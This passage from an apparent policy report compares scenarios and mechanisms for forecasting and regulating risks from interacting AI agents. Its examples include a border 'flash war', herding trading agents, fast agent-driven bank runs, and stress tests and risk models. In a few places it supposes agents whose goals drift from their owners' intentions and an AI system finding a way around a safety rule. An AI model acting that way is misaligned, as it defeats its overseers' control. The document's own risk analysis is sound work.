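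If none of these conditions holds, a scenario adds little. For example, anyone who knew the two booksellers' multipliers could work out what would happen to the price of the fly genetics textbook, and a story about a particular week would not improve the answer.

### Scenarios miss interactions too

A scenario follows only one route. Ten scenarios, each with a different sequence of three risk factors, would cover less than 5% of the 210 possible sequences. Writers choose from the sequences they can think of, so they are likely to neglect the same unfamiliar causes as the people who saw a shortened fault tree. Even Jackson and colleagues, who think modellers should build scenarios, warn that one representative attack may not cover the risks of a single year.

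The Flash Crash also looks easier to foresee now than it was. In an experiment first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found that telling people that an event had a particular outcome made them judge that outcome more likely and changed which facts they considered relevant. Both effects occurred whether or not the reported outcome was true.

Before the crash, the firms' automatic pauses were one detail among thousands, though they look like an obvious danger to a reader who knows about the penny shares. Even afterward, the two regulators needed almost five months and many interviews to reconstruct what had happened. A neat but mistaken account of the causes could make the crash seem just as foreseeable. If the trouble began before 2:32, a writer who started every scenario with a large automated sale would be preparing for the wrong event.

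### A test that looks forward

To find out which method reveals more interactions, researchers need analysts to make their predictions before anyone knows what will go wrong. Simulated groups of AI agents suit this test because researchers can run each group thousands of times after collecting the predictions.

The organisers would build a varied set of systems, such as markets, software teams and automated defences. They would randomly assign teams of analysts to one of five methods and give every team the same information and the same eight hours:

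- working through a list of mechanisms
- writing scenarios
- using STPA
- using no set method
- spending half the time on a list and half on scenarios

Each team would submit up to 20 predictions, each naming the trigger, the agents involved and the harm. The limit would prevent a team from winning by predicting everything, and a vague answer such as "feedback" would get no credit without the required details. Judges who don't know which method a team used would compare the predictions with the failures in the simulations. To identify interactions between causes, the organisers would rerun each failed simulation with one cause removed at a time, and then with each cause alone.

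Suppose teams with lists predict 30% of the interaction failures and teams that write scenarios predict 45%. The organisers would need about 160 attempts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, for example 20 teams each trying to predict eight failures. A team that predicts one failure is more likely to predict others, so 40 teams per method would be safer.

The organisers should also count predictions that never come true, since engineers would waste time on them. They could then repeat the comparison with real products, collecting sealed predictions before each launch and checking them against a year of incident reports. Scenario teams might find more interactions while list teams find more failures overall, and then the mixed method could beat both. If scenario teams found no more interactions than list teams, the strongest argument for the extra work of writing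 scenarios would fail.

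## How forecasters can use scenarios and mechanisms

The closest thing to such a contest so far is a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011. Five university groups competed to put accurate probabilities on world events. One group, which included Tetlock, randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

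### Forty-five minutes of training

Each course took about 45 minutes at the start of the year. In scenario training, people practised imagining new futures, considering more possibilities and drawing decision trees. They also learned not to overestimate change, and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities totalling more than 100%, as Tetlock's experts had done. In probability training, they learned to start from a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency a forecaster can look up. They also learned to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence.

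The forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could change their answers until a question closed. The group used the Brier score to measure accuracy. If *f* is the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score on a yes-or-no question is:

(*f* − *o*)² + ((1 − *f*) − (1 − *o*))²

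A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

In the first year, probability training beat scenario training, which beat no training. These are the average scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

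| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In a team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In a team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The gains from training were small. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the actual outcome a 53% chance scores 0.44, and one who gives it 55% scores about 0.40 (lower is better). By the last week, working in a team had improved scores more than either training course had, and waiting for news had helped most.

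The evidence that probability training works better than scenario training is also weaker than the ranking suggests. The group later reanalysed the first year's results for only the 384 people who had attempted more than 30 questions. Among them, scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, which is no real difference. From the second year the trainers merged the two courses, and trained forecasters beat untrained ones by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three years. So there is good evidence that an hour or less of training helps, but little evidence about which kind is better.

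In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show what kind of reasoning they had used for each forecast. Those who said they had compared the event with similar past events tended to be more accurate. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that mechanisms could help forecasters by pointing them to similar past events. There have been no flash wars to count, but a forecaster who knows the mechanism can look up how often automated defences have fired at the wrong target. The Patriot shooting in Iraq is one such case, although it didn't lead to a war.

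The tournament is a weaker guide to AI catastrophes. Its questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, and none concerned a catastrophe without precedent. Its scenario training was mostly a course in considering alternatives, with some probability theory, which is quite different from writing or reading a full story like the Production Web.

### Near questions about distant futures

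*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, Foreign Affairs, 2020) reports that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. Scenarios can look much further ahead, but when they range from triumph to collapse, a government can't tell from them which one to prepare for. The article therefore proposes that planners imagine several contrasting futures and that forecasters attach a "question cluster" to each, which is a set of short-term forecasting questions whose answers show whether the world is moving towards that scenario.

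Their example starts from four futures for China in 2050 that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had described. The futures differ roughly in how strong China's economy and its political leadership are. For the most successful one, "Triumphant China", the suggested cluster included these questions:

- Will China control Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, on December 31, 2020?
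- Will China's economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will China's international television network have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America?

Each question has to pass what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the question meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails because people disagree about what counts as a threat or an interest.

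American intelligence agencies have used something similar since the early 1960s, when they listed actions, such as large troop movements, that might come before a communist attack. Such lists can mislead, because analysts who have imagined an attack tend to see signs of one. Scoblic and Tetlock argue that precise questions reduce this bias, and that a varied cluster of questions limits the damage from any one misleading sign. Forecasts can also provide a warning before anything has happened. If good forecasters raise the chance that China will take the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy can act on that immediately.

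The article makes a good case for question clusters but doesn't test them, and one of its own questions, about China's economic growth, turned out to be nearly useless. China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023. Its growth had not exceeded 10% since 2010, so almost everyone expected the answer to be no, whichever of the four futures they believed in. A question is informative only if its answer is in doubt and would change the forecast.

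Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute have tried a similar combination for AI. In a workshop, they described four possible states of the world in 2030 and used forecasts from professionals and subject experts to look for the policies that would most reduce the risk.

### Which questions are worth asking?

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how informative a question is. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record). Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would considerably change that estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a revised estimate for each branch. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight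 superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

From these estimates the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much the answer would change a person's forecast on average. A question about an event that would greatly change the forecast still has a low value if the event almost certainly won't happen. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. On average, its answer would remove about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

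The popular questions were easy to beat because nobody had chosen them for how much they reveal about extinction. The sample was only eight people, who each spent at most a minute on each question. More fundamentally, the superforecasters were predicting how their own views would change. They may react differently when the events happen. Even if they react as expected, they may be wrong about how the events relate to extinction, in which case an "informative" answer will mislead them. The institute suggests checking their reactions as the questions start to resolve in 2030.

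### Forecasting the border

The border example can show how these pieces fit together. A small team wants to forecast a flash war there, and settles on this question:

*Before January 1, 2032, will the two states' automated defences exchange fire in at least two sectors within an hour, without either army having ordered a shot?*

One member writes the story, in this case the familiar one about the stray drone. The others do not read it until they have made a first estimate.

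The writer then removes incidental details (the wind, the two kilometres and the three soldiers) and keeps the four steps the story needs: both states let their defences fire without approval, some incident sets one system off, each reply is larger than the last, and nobody stops the exchange before it spreads. The larger replies are necessary for this story, but the fighting could spread without them if a hacker controlled batteries on both sides.

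The writer then lists other routes to war. A fishing boat or a false radar echo is only a different trigger for the same process, so it adds little to the list. The hacker is a separate route, and so is a faulty update if both armies bought the same software. The writer also describes a night on which the drone strays and nothing happens, so that readers don't see only routes to war.

The other members now give their estimates, which average 3% before reading, when they have only the question and basic facts about the border, and 9% after. The increase could come from learning or mere persuasion, so each of them has to name the step that changed their mind. Two hadn't considered that neither commander would dare to stop first, which is a good reason to raise an estimate. A third can't name anything and returns to their earlier estimate.

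As a check, the team makes a separate estimate from two broad steps. It thinks there is a 40% chance that both states will let their defences fire without approval at some point before 2032, and a 15% chance that fighting will then spread by any route:

0.4 × 15% = 6%

The team's estimate has only two steps, so it avoids most of the problems of long chains, and the phrase "by any route" includes rival routes to the same outcome. The team adopts 6% as its estimate and writes five questions that all resolve by the end of 2027.

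| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will both states confirm that border batteries may fire without approval for each shot? | 30% | 13% | 3% | 4.2 |
| Will both systems fire within ten seconds of detecting a target in public exercises? | 50% | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Will the states open a direct line for reporting lost drones? | 20% | 2% | 7% | 1.6 |
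| Will one state shoot down a drone and the other fire back within an hour? | 2% | 40% | 5.3% | 1.4 |
| Will border monitors count at least 20 stray drones in the year? | 50% | 7% | 5% | 1.0 |

The last column is a simple version of the value of information. For the question about firing rules, a yes raises the forecast by 7 points and a no lowers it by 3, so the average change is:

0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2

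The team can also check each row for contradictions. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 6%. Otherwise, the team already expects its forecast to move in a particular direction and should change it now.

An exchange of fire over a drone would be by far the most alarming answer, but it is so unlikely that the question about firing rules is three times as informative on average. The team should still watch for an exchange of fire, because the team would need to act the same day.

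At the end of 2027, suppose that both states have confirmed the firing rules, both systems fire within ten seconds, and there is no direct line. The team can combine the answers by using odds. A forecast of 6% means odds of 6 to 94. The answer about firing rules would by itself raise the forecast to 13%, or odds of 13 to 87, so it multiplies the odds by about 2.34. The answer about speed multiplies them by 1.36, and the missing line by 1.18:

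(6 / 94) × 2.34 × 1.36 × 1.18 ≈ 0.24

Odds of 0.24 to 1 are a probability of about 19%, which is probably too high. Armies that let machines fire without approval will usually have fast machines, so the answer about speed may add nothing to what the team already knew from the firing rules. Leaving out the speed answer gives 15%. A team can avoid this kind of double counting by estimating in advance how much the speed answer would change the odds if the firing rules were already known.

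The team should not wait until December to revise its forecast. In the tournament's second year, Mellers and colleagues put the best 2% of the first year's forecasters into elite teams. These superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for people in ordinary teams. In the last week they scored 0.07, compared with 0.16 for trained ordinary teams (lower is better). They were also more talented and motivated than most people, so frequent revision can't explain all of their advantage.

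Although nobody will ever know whether 6% was the right figure for this border, the team can score its five short-term forecasts. If it covers enough borders, it can also check whether firing rules and fast systems are associated with more shooting.

### Scoring "AI 2027"

The best-known scenario with checkable claims is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario also gives figures for test scores, company revenues and computing power.

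The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares those figures with what happened and estimates how fast reality is moving relative to the story. The answer in early 2026 was about 65% of the predicted pace. In the story, the final acceleration starts around 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would start after:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

That would be in late 2027. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

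Some of the individual predictions were good. The story gave its leading company annual revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that AI would score 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a separate survey, whose respondents expected a score of 88% on the same test by the end of the year. The result was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. On this thin evidence, writing a detailed story didn't make its authors' short-term forecasts noticeably worse than other people's.

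A single figure for pace depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions in the first grading were about computing power, and averaging all 15 equally gives 75% instead of 65%. The authors explained this choice and published their data, but they were grading their own predictions. Some errors also have nothing to do with pace. In the story, the Chinese government brings its AI projects together in mid-2026, but the August grading found no sign that it had done so. If events diverge from the story altogether, measuring their pace against it makes little sense.

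The scores also measure the story's timing better than its dangers. People who expect a catastrophe and people who expect AI to remain under control can both predict rapidly growing revenue, so an accurate revenue forecast is little evidence for either view. A question cluster for the catastrophe would need questions that the two groups answer differently.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times, first moving its dates later during 2025. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the date by which he gives AI a 50% chance of having automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Kokotajlo then wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The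 AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, so outsiders could not judge how large the change should have been.

### When there may be no early signs

The fighting in the border example lasts eleven minutes. A forecaster who checks a question cluster every month, or even every hour, would probably see nothing unusual before it started.

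The tournament included a real event of this kind. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone between September and the end of December 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the share of past periods of that length with such deaths, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams averaged a very poor score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

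That doesn't mean the trained teams made a mistake. If such a death occurs in one period out of five, 20% is the right starting point, and lowering the estimate as time runs out is also right. The teams could use the past record to estimate how dangerous those waters were, but they could not have known about the fisherman, however skilled they were.

Forecasters can do the same for fast failures between AI systems by tracking the conditions that make them possible, even if they can't foresee the trigger. A drone can stray without notice, but an army can't give its batteries permission to fire alone without first buying the equipment, writing the rules and training the crews. That takes years and leaves traces in budgets, manuals and exercises. Two conditions seem particularly worth tracking:

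- **Delegated authority.** This is what a system may do without a person's approval. For a company's purchasing agent, it could be the largest order that the agent can place by itself.
- **Response speed.** The important comparison is with the time people need to step in. If each system replies within 8 seconds and an officer needs 90 seconds to learn that a drone is lost, the two sides can fire about 11 times before the officer knows what is going on.

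This is a good answer to the objection, but it rests on reasoning rather than on a record of successful forecasts. It also does not predict the date. The border team can say that the danger has risen from 6% to 15%, but not whether the next windy night will be the bad one.

Forecasters can also easily misread quiet years. A border with a 1.5% chance of war each year has about a 93% chance of staying at peace for five years, while one with a 0.1% chance has a 99.5% chance. Five peaceful years therefore barely help distinguish the two, and a forecaster who greatly lowers the estimate because nothing has happened yet is making an error.

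Secrecy is a harder problem. Armies have good reasons to hide their firing rules, and Anthropic's redactions show that companies withhold evidence too. If a question resolves as yes only when both states confirm their rules, a no may mean either that they require human approval or that they are keeping their rules secret. It is better to ask about what outsiders can observe, such as how many operators each battery has or how fast it fires in an exercise. The team should also decide beforehand what it will conclude if no information becomes public.

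An autonomous economy would present forecasters with the opposite difficulty, because it would produce plenty of signs but most would be ambiguous. Growing trade between automated firms fits the early years of the Production Web, but it also fits a prosperous economy that people still control. Questions about whether people can take back control are more useful. One of the most informative questions in McCaslin and colleagues' study comes close to this. It resolves as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do serious administrative harm, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. By then people would already have lost a good deal of control, so forecasters also need questions about smaller losses, such as how many days an automated firm takes to obey a regulator's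 order to stop.

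## How governments and regulators can use scenarios and mechanisms

A government can often act on a disaster scenario without knowing how likely it is. It can run a stress test to see how an institution or system, such as the country's banks or defences, would cope with a specified severe shock, and then fix the weaknesses it finds. Financial regulators have used stress tests for years and are now working out how to apply them to AI.

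### Acting without a probability

Suppose a regulator tells a bank to assume that house prices fall by a third and unemployment doubles. If the bank would run out of capital under those conditions, it has a weakness, whether the chance of such a slump is 1% or 10%. Touzet and colleagues explain that regulators choose fixed, "severe-but-plausible" scenarios for these tests.

"Plausible" is still a rough judgement about probability, and a regulator can't prepare for everything. But a rough judgement is often enough. Suppose a failure would cost £20 billion, and a safeguard that reliably prevents it costs £10 million a year. The safeguard is worth buying if the annual chance of the failure is above:

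£10 million / £20 billion = 0.05%

An official who puts the chance of the harm at 1% and another who puts it at 10% should both buy the safeguard. If the safeguard cost £1 billion a year, it would be worth buying only if the chance were above 5%, so they would have to settle their disagreement first.

Most stress tests examine one bank at a time, so they can miss what happens when banks react to each other. For example, each bank might plan to survive by selling government bonds, but those plans may fail if every bank sells on the same day. The Bank of England therefore runs a system-wide exploratory scenario, in which banks, funds and other firms respond to a shock over several rounds as they learn what the others have done. After the first exercise, the Bank began exploring changes to strengthen the market for short-term loans backed by British government bonds, according to its *Financial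 Stability Report* (July 2026).

The second exercise, due to finish in 2027, covers private markets, where firms borrow and raise money outside the public exchanges. An unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) said that turmoil caused by AI is among the options for the third, and another source said that the Bank had decided nothing yet. A parliamentary committee has urged the Bank to run stress tests specifically on AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, agreed in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that such tests are valuable, and wrote that the Bank was working AI scenarios into its existing tests.

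An "AI stress test" can mean different things. The current exercise already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that a separate test in 2027 will cover cyberattacks that use advanced AI. Both are sensible, but neither is mainly about AI agents at different firms reacting to one another. A test of that danger would be harder to run because managers can tell the Bank how they would respond to a crash but may not know how their firm's agents would.

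### Herds and bank runs

Breeden described the main worry about trading agents in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026). If many agents respond in the same way to the same trigger, they could make a market's swings much larger, especially if their goals have drifted from what their owners intended.

To find out when agents would behave like this, the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents built on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare these agents with simpler programs that follow fixed rules, study what makes agents act alike, and explore interventions that might change their behaviour. The comparison matters because older trading software can herd too. The project started in June 2026 and was still under way in late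 November, so regulators can't yet base a rule on its results.

Breeden suggested that this research could explore two remedies, though she did not propose either as a rule. One is to give agents goals that take account of public policy. The other is a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

Changing agents' goals could prevent the selling from starting. But a fund whose agent holds back while everyone else sells may lose money for its clients, so few firms would make this change unless their competitors had to as well. A circuit breaker works even if nobody knows why the agents are selling, though the Flash Crash showed that it needs to stop buyers and sellers together. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins, and agents that restart with the same model and the same data may sell again. A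 five-second halt was enough to bring some buyers back in 2010, but engineers might need hours to find a fault in an AI model, and investors could not sell during a halt that long.

Agents could also speed up a bank run. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that widespread use of autonomous systems could make deposits move faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks this could happen even if every system works as intended.

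An invented example shows why speed matters. A bank has £3 billion that it can pay out immediately, and it needs a day to arrange an emergency loan. If worried customers withdraw £500 million a day, the money lasts six days, but if their AI agents withdraw that much every hour, it runs out in six hours and the bank fails before the loan arrives. This happens even though each agent serves its owner well by moving savings out of a bank that looks unsafe.

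The bank could protect itself by arranging the loan in advance. Another remedy is to limit what agents can do with an account, and some financial institutions already restrict access by outside agents. Such limits would slow a run, but they would also stop a customer's agent from moving savings to an account that pays more interest.

| Subject | Story | Mechanism | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
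| Project Logos | None written in advance, though a run of the simulation could produce one | Similar agents buy and sell together | Change how firms design their agents |
| The next system-wide exercise, if it covers AI | AI causes turmoil that spreads between firms | Firms' responses make each other's losses worse | Fix the weaknesses that the exercise finds |
| Breeden on circuit breakers | Faulty AI models cause a market meltdown | Agents respond alike to the same trigger | Stop trading across the market |
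| The committee's warning about deposits | None in detail; the six-hour run is an invention | Agents move money faster than people can respond | Arrange loans in advance and limit agents' access |

The regulators have described the mechanisms in more detail than the scenarios. They have not yet set out who would sell first, who would notice, or who could stop the selling. A system-wide exercise could supply those details.

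There is still some time to do this, because the committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited. In an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that these detailed results come from 105 firms and don't describe the whole sector, so the 2% is about two firms. Even so, the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) observed that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

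### From hazard to harm

A stress test shows whether a system would survive a given shock. To decide how much to spend on preventing the shock, a regulator also needs some idea of how often it will happen and how much damage it will do. Structured risk modelling tries to provide this by attaching estimates to the steps of a scenario.

Touzet and colleagues define a scenario as a chain of events leading from one hazard, meaning a source of danger, to one concrete harm. It should list the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, and the barriers that could stop the chain at each point. Here is a version of the border example with three barriers and invented estimates.

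| Part of the scenario | At the border | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A western drone loses its signal and crosses the border | 10 times a year |
| Existing condition | Both armies let their defences fire without approval | Already true |
| First barrier | Eastern software recognises lost drones | Fails 10% of the time |
| Second barrier | Western software checks where the drone was before it strikes back | Fails 5% of the time |
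| Third barrier | The two capitals stop the exchange by hotline | Fails 20% of the time |
| Harm | Fighting spreads to several sectors | 400 deaths |

Each failure rate assumes that the earlier barriers have already failed. The chance that a stray drone leads to wider fighting is therefore:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying three things: how often the chain starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. At the border this gives:

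10 × 0.001 × 400 = 4 deaths a year on average

This is about one war every hundred years, with 400 deaths each time. The calculation also helps the armies choose what to improve. Halving the failure rate of any one barrier halves the risk, so they should start with the barrier cheapest to improve.

Murray and colleagues tested their method on AI-assisted cyberattacks. They first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how much an AI model with a given test score would change each factor in that estimate, such as the number of attackers or their chance of success. The experts give ranges, and a computer repeatedly draws values from them to produce a range for the total risk.

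The method suits a flash war better than an autonomous economy. Murray and colleagues don't claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption. The Production Web is such a risk, because it has no single event, like the stray drone, from which to start counting.

### Lessons from five industries

Touzet and colleagues looked at how five industries model risk. All five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the danger.

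| Industry | Fixed requirement or rating | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A reactor must survive specified accidents, such as a major coolant pipe breaking | Engineers estimate how often thousands of accident sequences would occur |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Airlines and manufacturers rate hazards by likelihood and severity |
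| Cybersecurity | Analysts score how severe a software flaw is, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Some firms estimate their yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Banks must undergo stress tests with fixed scenarios | Banks estimate the chance of losing more than a set amount |
| US Navy submarines | Builders must have verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight | Engineers use it mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

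The nuclear industry shows why one approach isn't enough. Its older method, checking plants against a fixed set of accidents, dealt poorly with combinations of equipment failure and human error like the one at Three Mile Island. The industry then relied much more on probability, but it kept the fixed requirements as a minimum.

Touzet and colleagues want the same mixture for AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove they cannot happen. No developer can do that at present. An engineer can list the accidents that a reactor must survive and use physics to show that it will survive them, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed, and it may find a way around a safety rule. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for urgent research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

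Regulators can already get a more modest guarantee by limiting what an agent can do. Nobody can prove what a trading agent will decide, but an exchange can use ordinary software to reject any order above a certain size, and engineers can check that software thoroughly. But a thousand agents that each sell slightly less than the limit could still crash the market. Limiting the total that one firm's agents can sell in a minute would help more, and a limit that covers several firms would help more still.

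### Who should do the modelling?

Touzet and colleagues describe one option in which regulators require developers to model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. They leave policymakers to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, according to Murray and colleagues, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

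The audit is essential because a developer benefits from reporting a low figure. The US Navy's submarine programme has a stronger version of this safeguard, which keeps design, control of materials, and construction and testing separate so that people can check each one independently.

A developer can model its own agents but knows little about its competitors' agents, and an auditor who examines one developer at a time has the same problem. To assess risks that come from interactions between different developers' agents, somebody has to combine the information. In its system-wide exercises, the Bank of England already asks competing firms how they would act and works out the combined effect of their actions. A regulator of AI agents could do the same, but it would need staff who can model these interactions and the legal power to demand information.

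### Problems with the models

Jackson and colleagues say that current AI risk models have several weaknesses besides treating related numbers as independent. These weaknesses apply at least as strongly to models of groups of agents.

Modellers can study only a few scenarios, so their estimate of the total risk is likely to be too low. This matters most when a regulator compares the estimate with a limit. Suppose the limit is a 2% chance of disaster a year. A developer models three scenarios whose risks add up to 1.5%, and scenarios that nobody thought of add another 1%. The regulator approves the system, although the real risk is 2.5%.

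Detailed models can also look more accurate than they are. The border calculation multiplied four numbers to get one war every hundred years. If all four are twice as high as they should be, the true rate is one war every 1,600 years. If all four are half what they should be, it is about one every six years. The errors probably won't all go in the same direction, but they could if the same experts supplied every number. Adding steps to the chain would make the model look more thorough, but it would also add numbers that could be wrong.

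Finally, nobody can check the results against experience. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but AI catastrophes have not happened, and the purpose of the models is to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, which can show that a model is stable but not that it is right. One is to vary each input and see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of stray drones barely affects a decision, the army doesn't need to count them precisely.

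More hopefully, the same paper finds that models with different estimates of a risk's size may still rank the same measures as most effective at reducing it. That ranking is enough for a government deciding where to spend money, but one deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs a cautious upper estimate of the risk, which current models are poorly suited to provide.

### The EU's Code of Practice

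Some rules already require work of this kind. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for signatories to estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define those methods, and experts don't agree on what they are. California's SB 53 also leaves the method largely open, but it sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

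Murray and colleagues list four kinds of risk that the Code treats as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Groups of agents could contribute to any of them. But a bank run or a pricing cartel among agents that are working as intended doesn't fit easily under any of the four. The border example is even harder to cover, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

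Each company's duties also cover only its own models. Two companies could both comply fully while nobody analyzes what happens when agents built on their models interact. A company could include its competitors' agents in its scenarios, but it would have to guess how those agents behave. It may not even know how its own customers use its model, since a customer such as a bank usually decides what instructions and powers to give the agent it deploys. The Code is therefore a reasonable tool for making developers think through their own systems, but a weak one for managing interactions between different developers' systems.

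### Which tool for which decision?

Standards have to cover cases that nobody has imagined, so they should usually target mechanisms. A rule that no automated reply may be larger than the attack it answers would apply to a stray drone, a fishing boat or a false radar echo, while a rule about lost drones would cover only the first. People taking part in an exercise, however, need a scenario, because they have to know what has happened, when, and what they have been told.

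| Decision | Better starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a standard | Mechanism | Limit how much money an agent can move without asking its owner |
| Testing a system before use | Mechanism, then simulation | Give several firms' agents the same false news and see whether they all sell |
| Monitoring | Mechanism | Track how often agents at different firms make the same trade within a second |
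| Running an exercise | Scenario | Have banks and regulators respond to a run that starts on a Saturday night |
| Writing a contingency plan | Scenario | Decide in advance who can halt trading and who can restart it |
| Finding gaps in authority | Scenario | Ask at each step who has the legal power to act |

Monitoring works better if firms also report failures that did no harm. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable for multi-agent risk because they are much more common than disasters, so regulators can collect enough reports of agents reacting to one another to count them. These reports are useful only if the firm can tell which agent started a transaction, whom it was acting for and what it had permission to do. The Financial Policy Committee expects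 firms to need these records.

Scenarios are especially useful for revealing gaps in authority. Suppose agents supplied by one technology company start moving deposits out of a British bank on a Saturday night. The bank's regulator can give orders to the bank, but the fault lies with the supplier. Britain has a scheme for overseeing outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but the Treasury first has to designate each supplier, and it had designated none when Breeden wrote to a parliamentary committee in April 2026. If the agents only gave customers general information and the customers then moved the money themselves, the tool might fall outside financial regulation, as the head of the FCA told the same committee in October. An official reading a list of mechanisms would see speed and shared suppliers, but might not notice that nobody had the power to make the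 supplier stop.

The Bank's planned exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents could expose gaps like these. It will be most useful if participants have to name the law they would use and the person they would call.

### Preparing for more than one story

A government that plans around one vivid scenario may be well protected only against that scenario. Touzet and colleagues warn that experts can give too much weight to a recent or widely publicised failure, and ministers probably do the same. If a war began with a stray drone, for example, most proposals afterwards would be about drones.

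A planner can guard against this by testing each measure against several scenarios. Suppose the border has, each year, a 1% chance of a war started by a stray drone, a 0.3% chance of one started by a hacker who takes control of batteries, and a 0.2% chance of one started by a faulty software update. The government can afford one of three measures. A line for reporting lost drones would prevent 70% of the wars started by drones and none of the others. A rule that an officer must approve the second shot would prevent 60% of the wars started by drones and half of the rest. Better cybersecurity would prevent two-thirds of the wars started by hackers.

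| Measure | Drone | Hacker | Faulty update | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Line for lost drones | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Approval for the second shot | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.65% |
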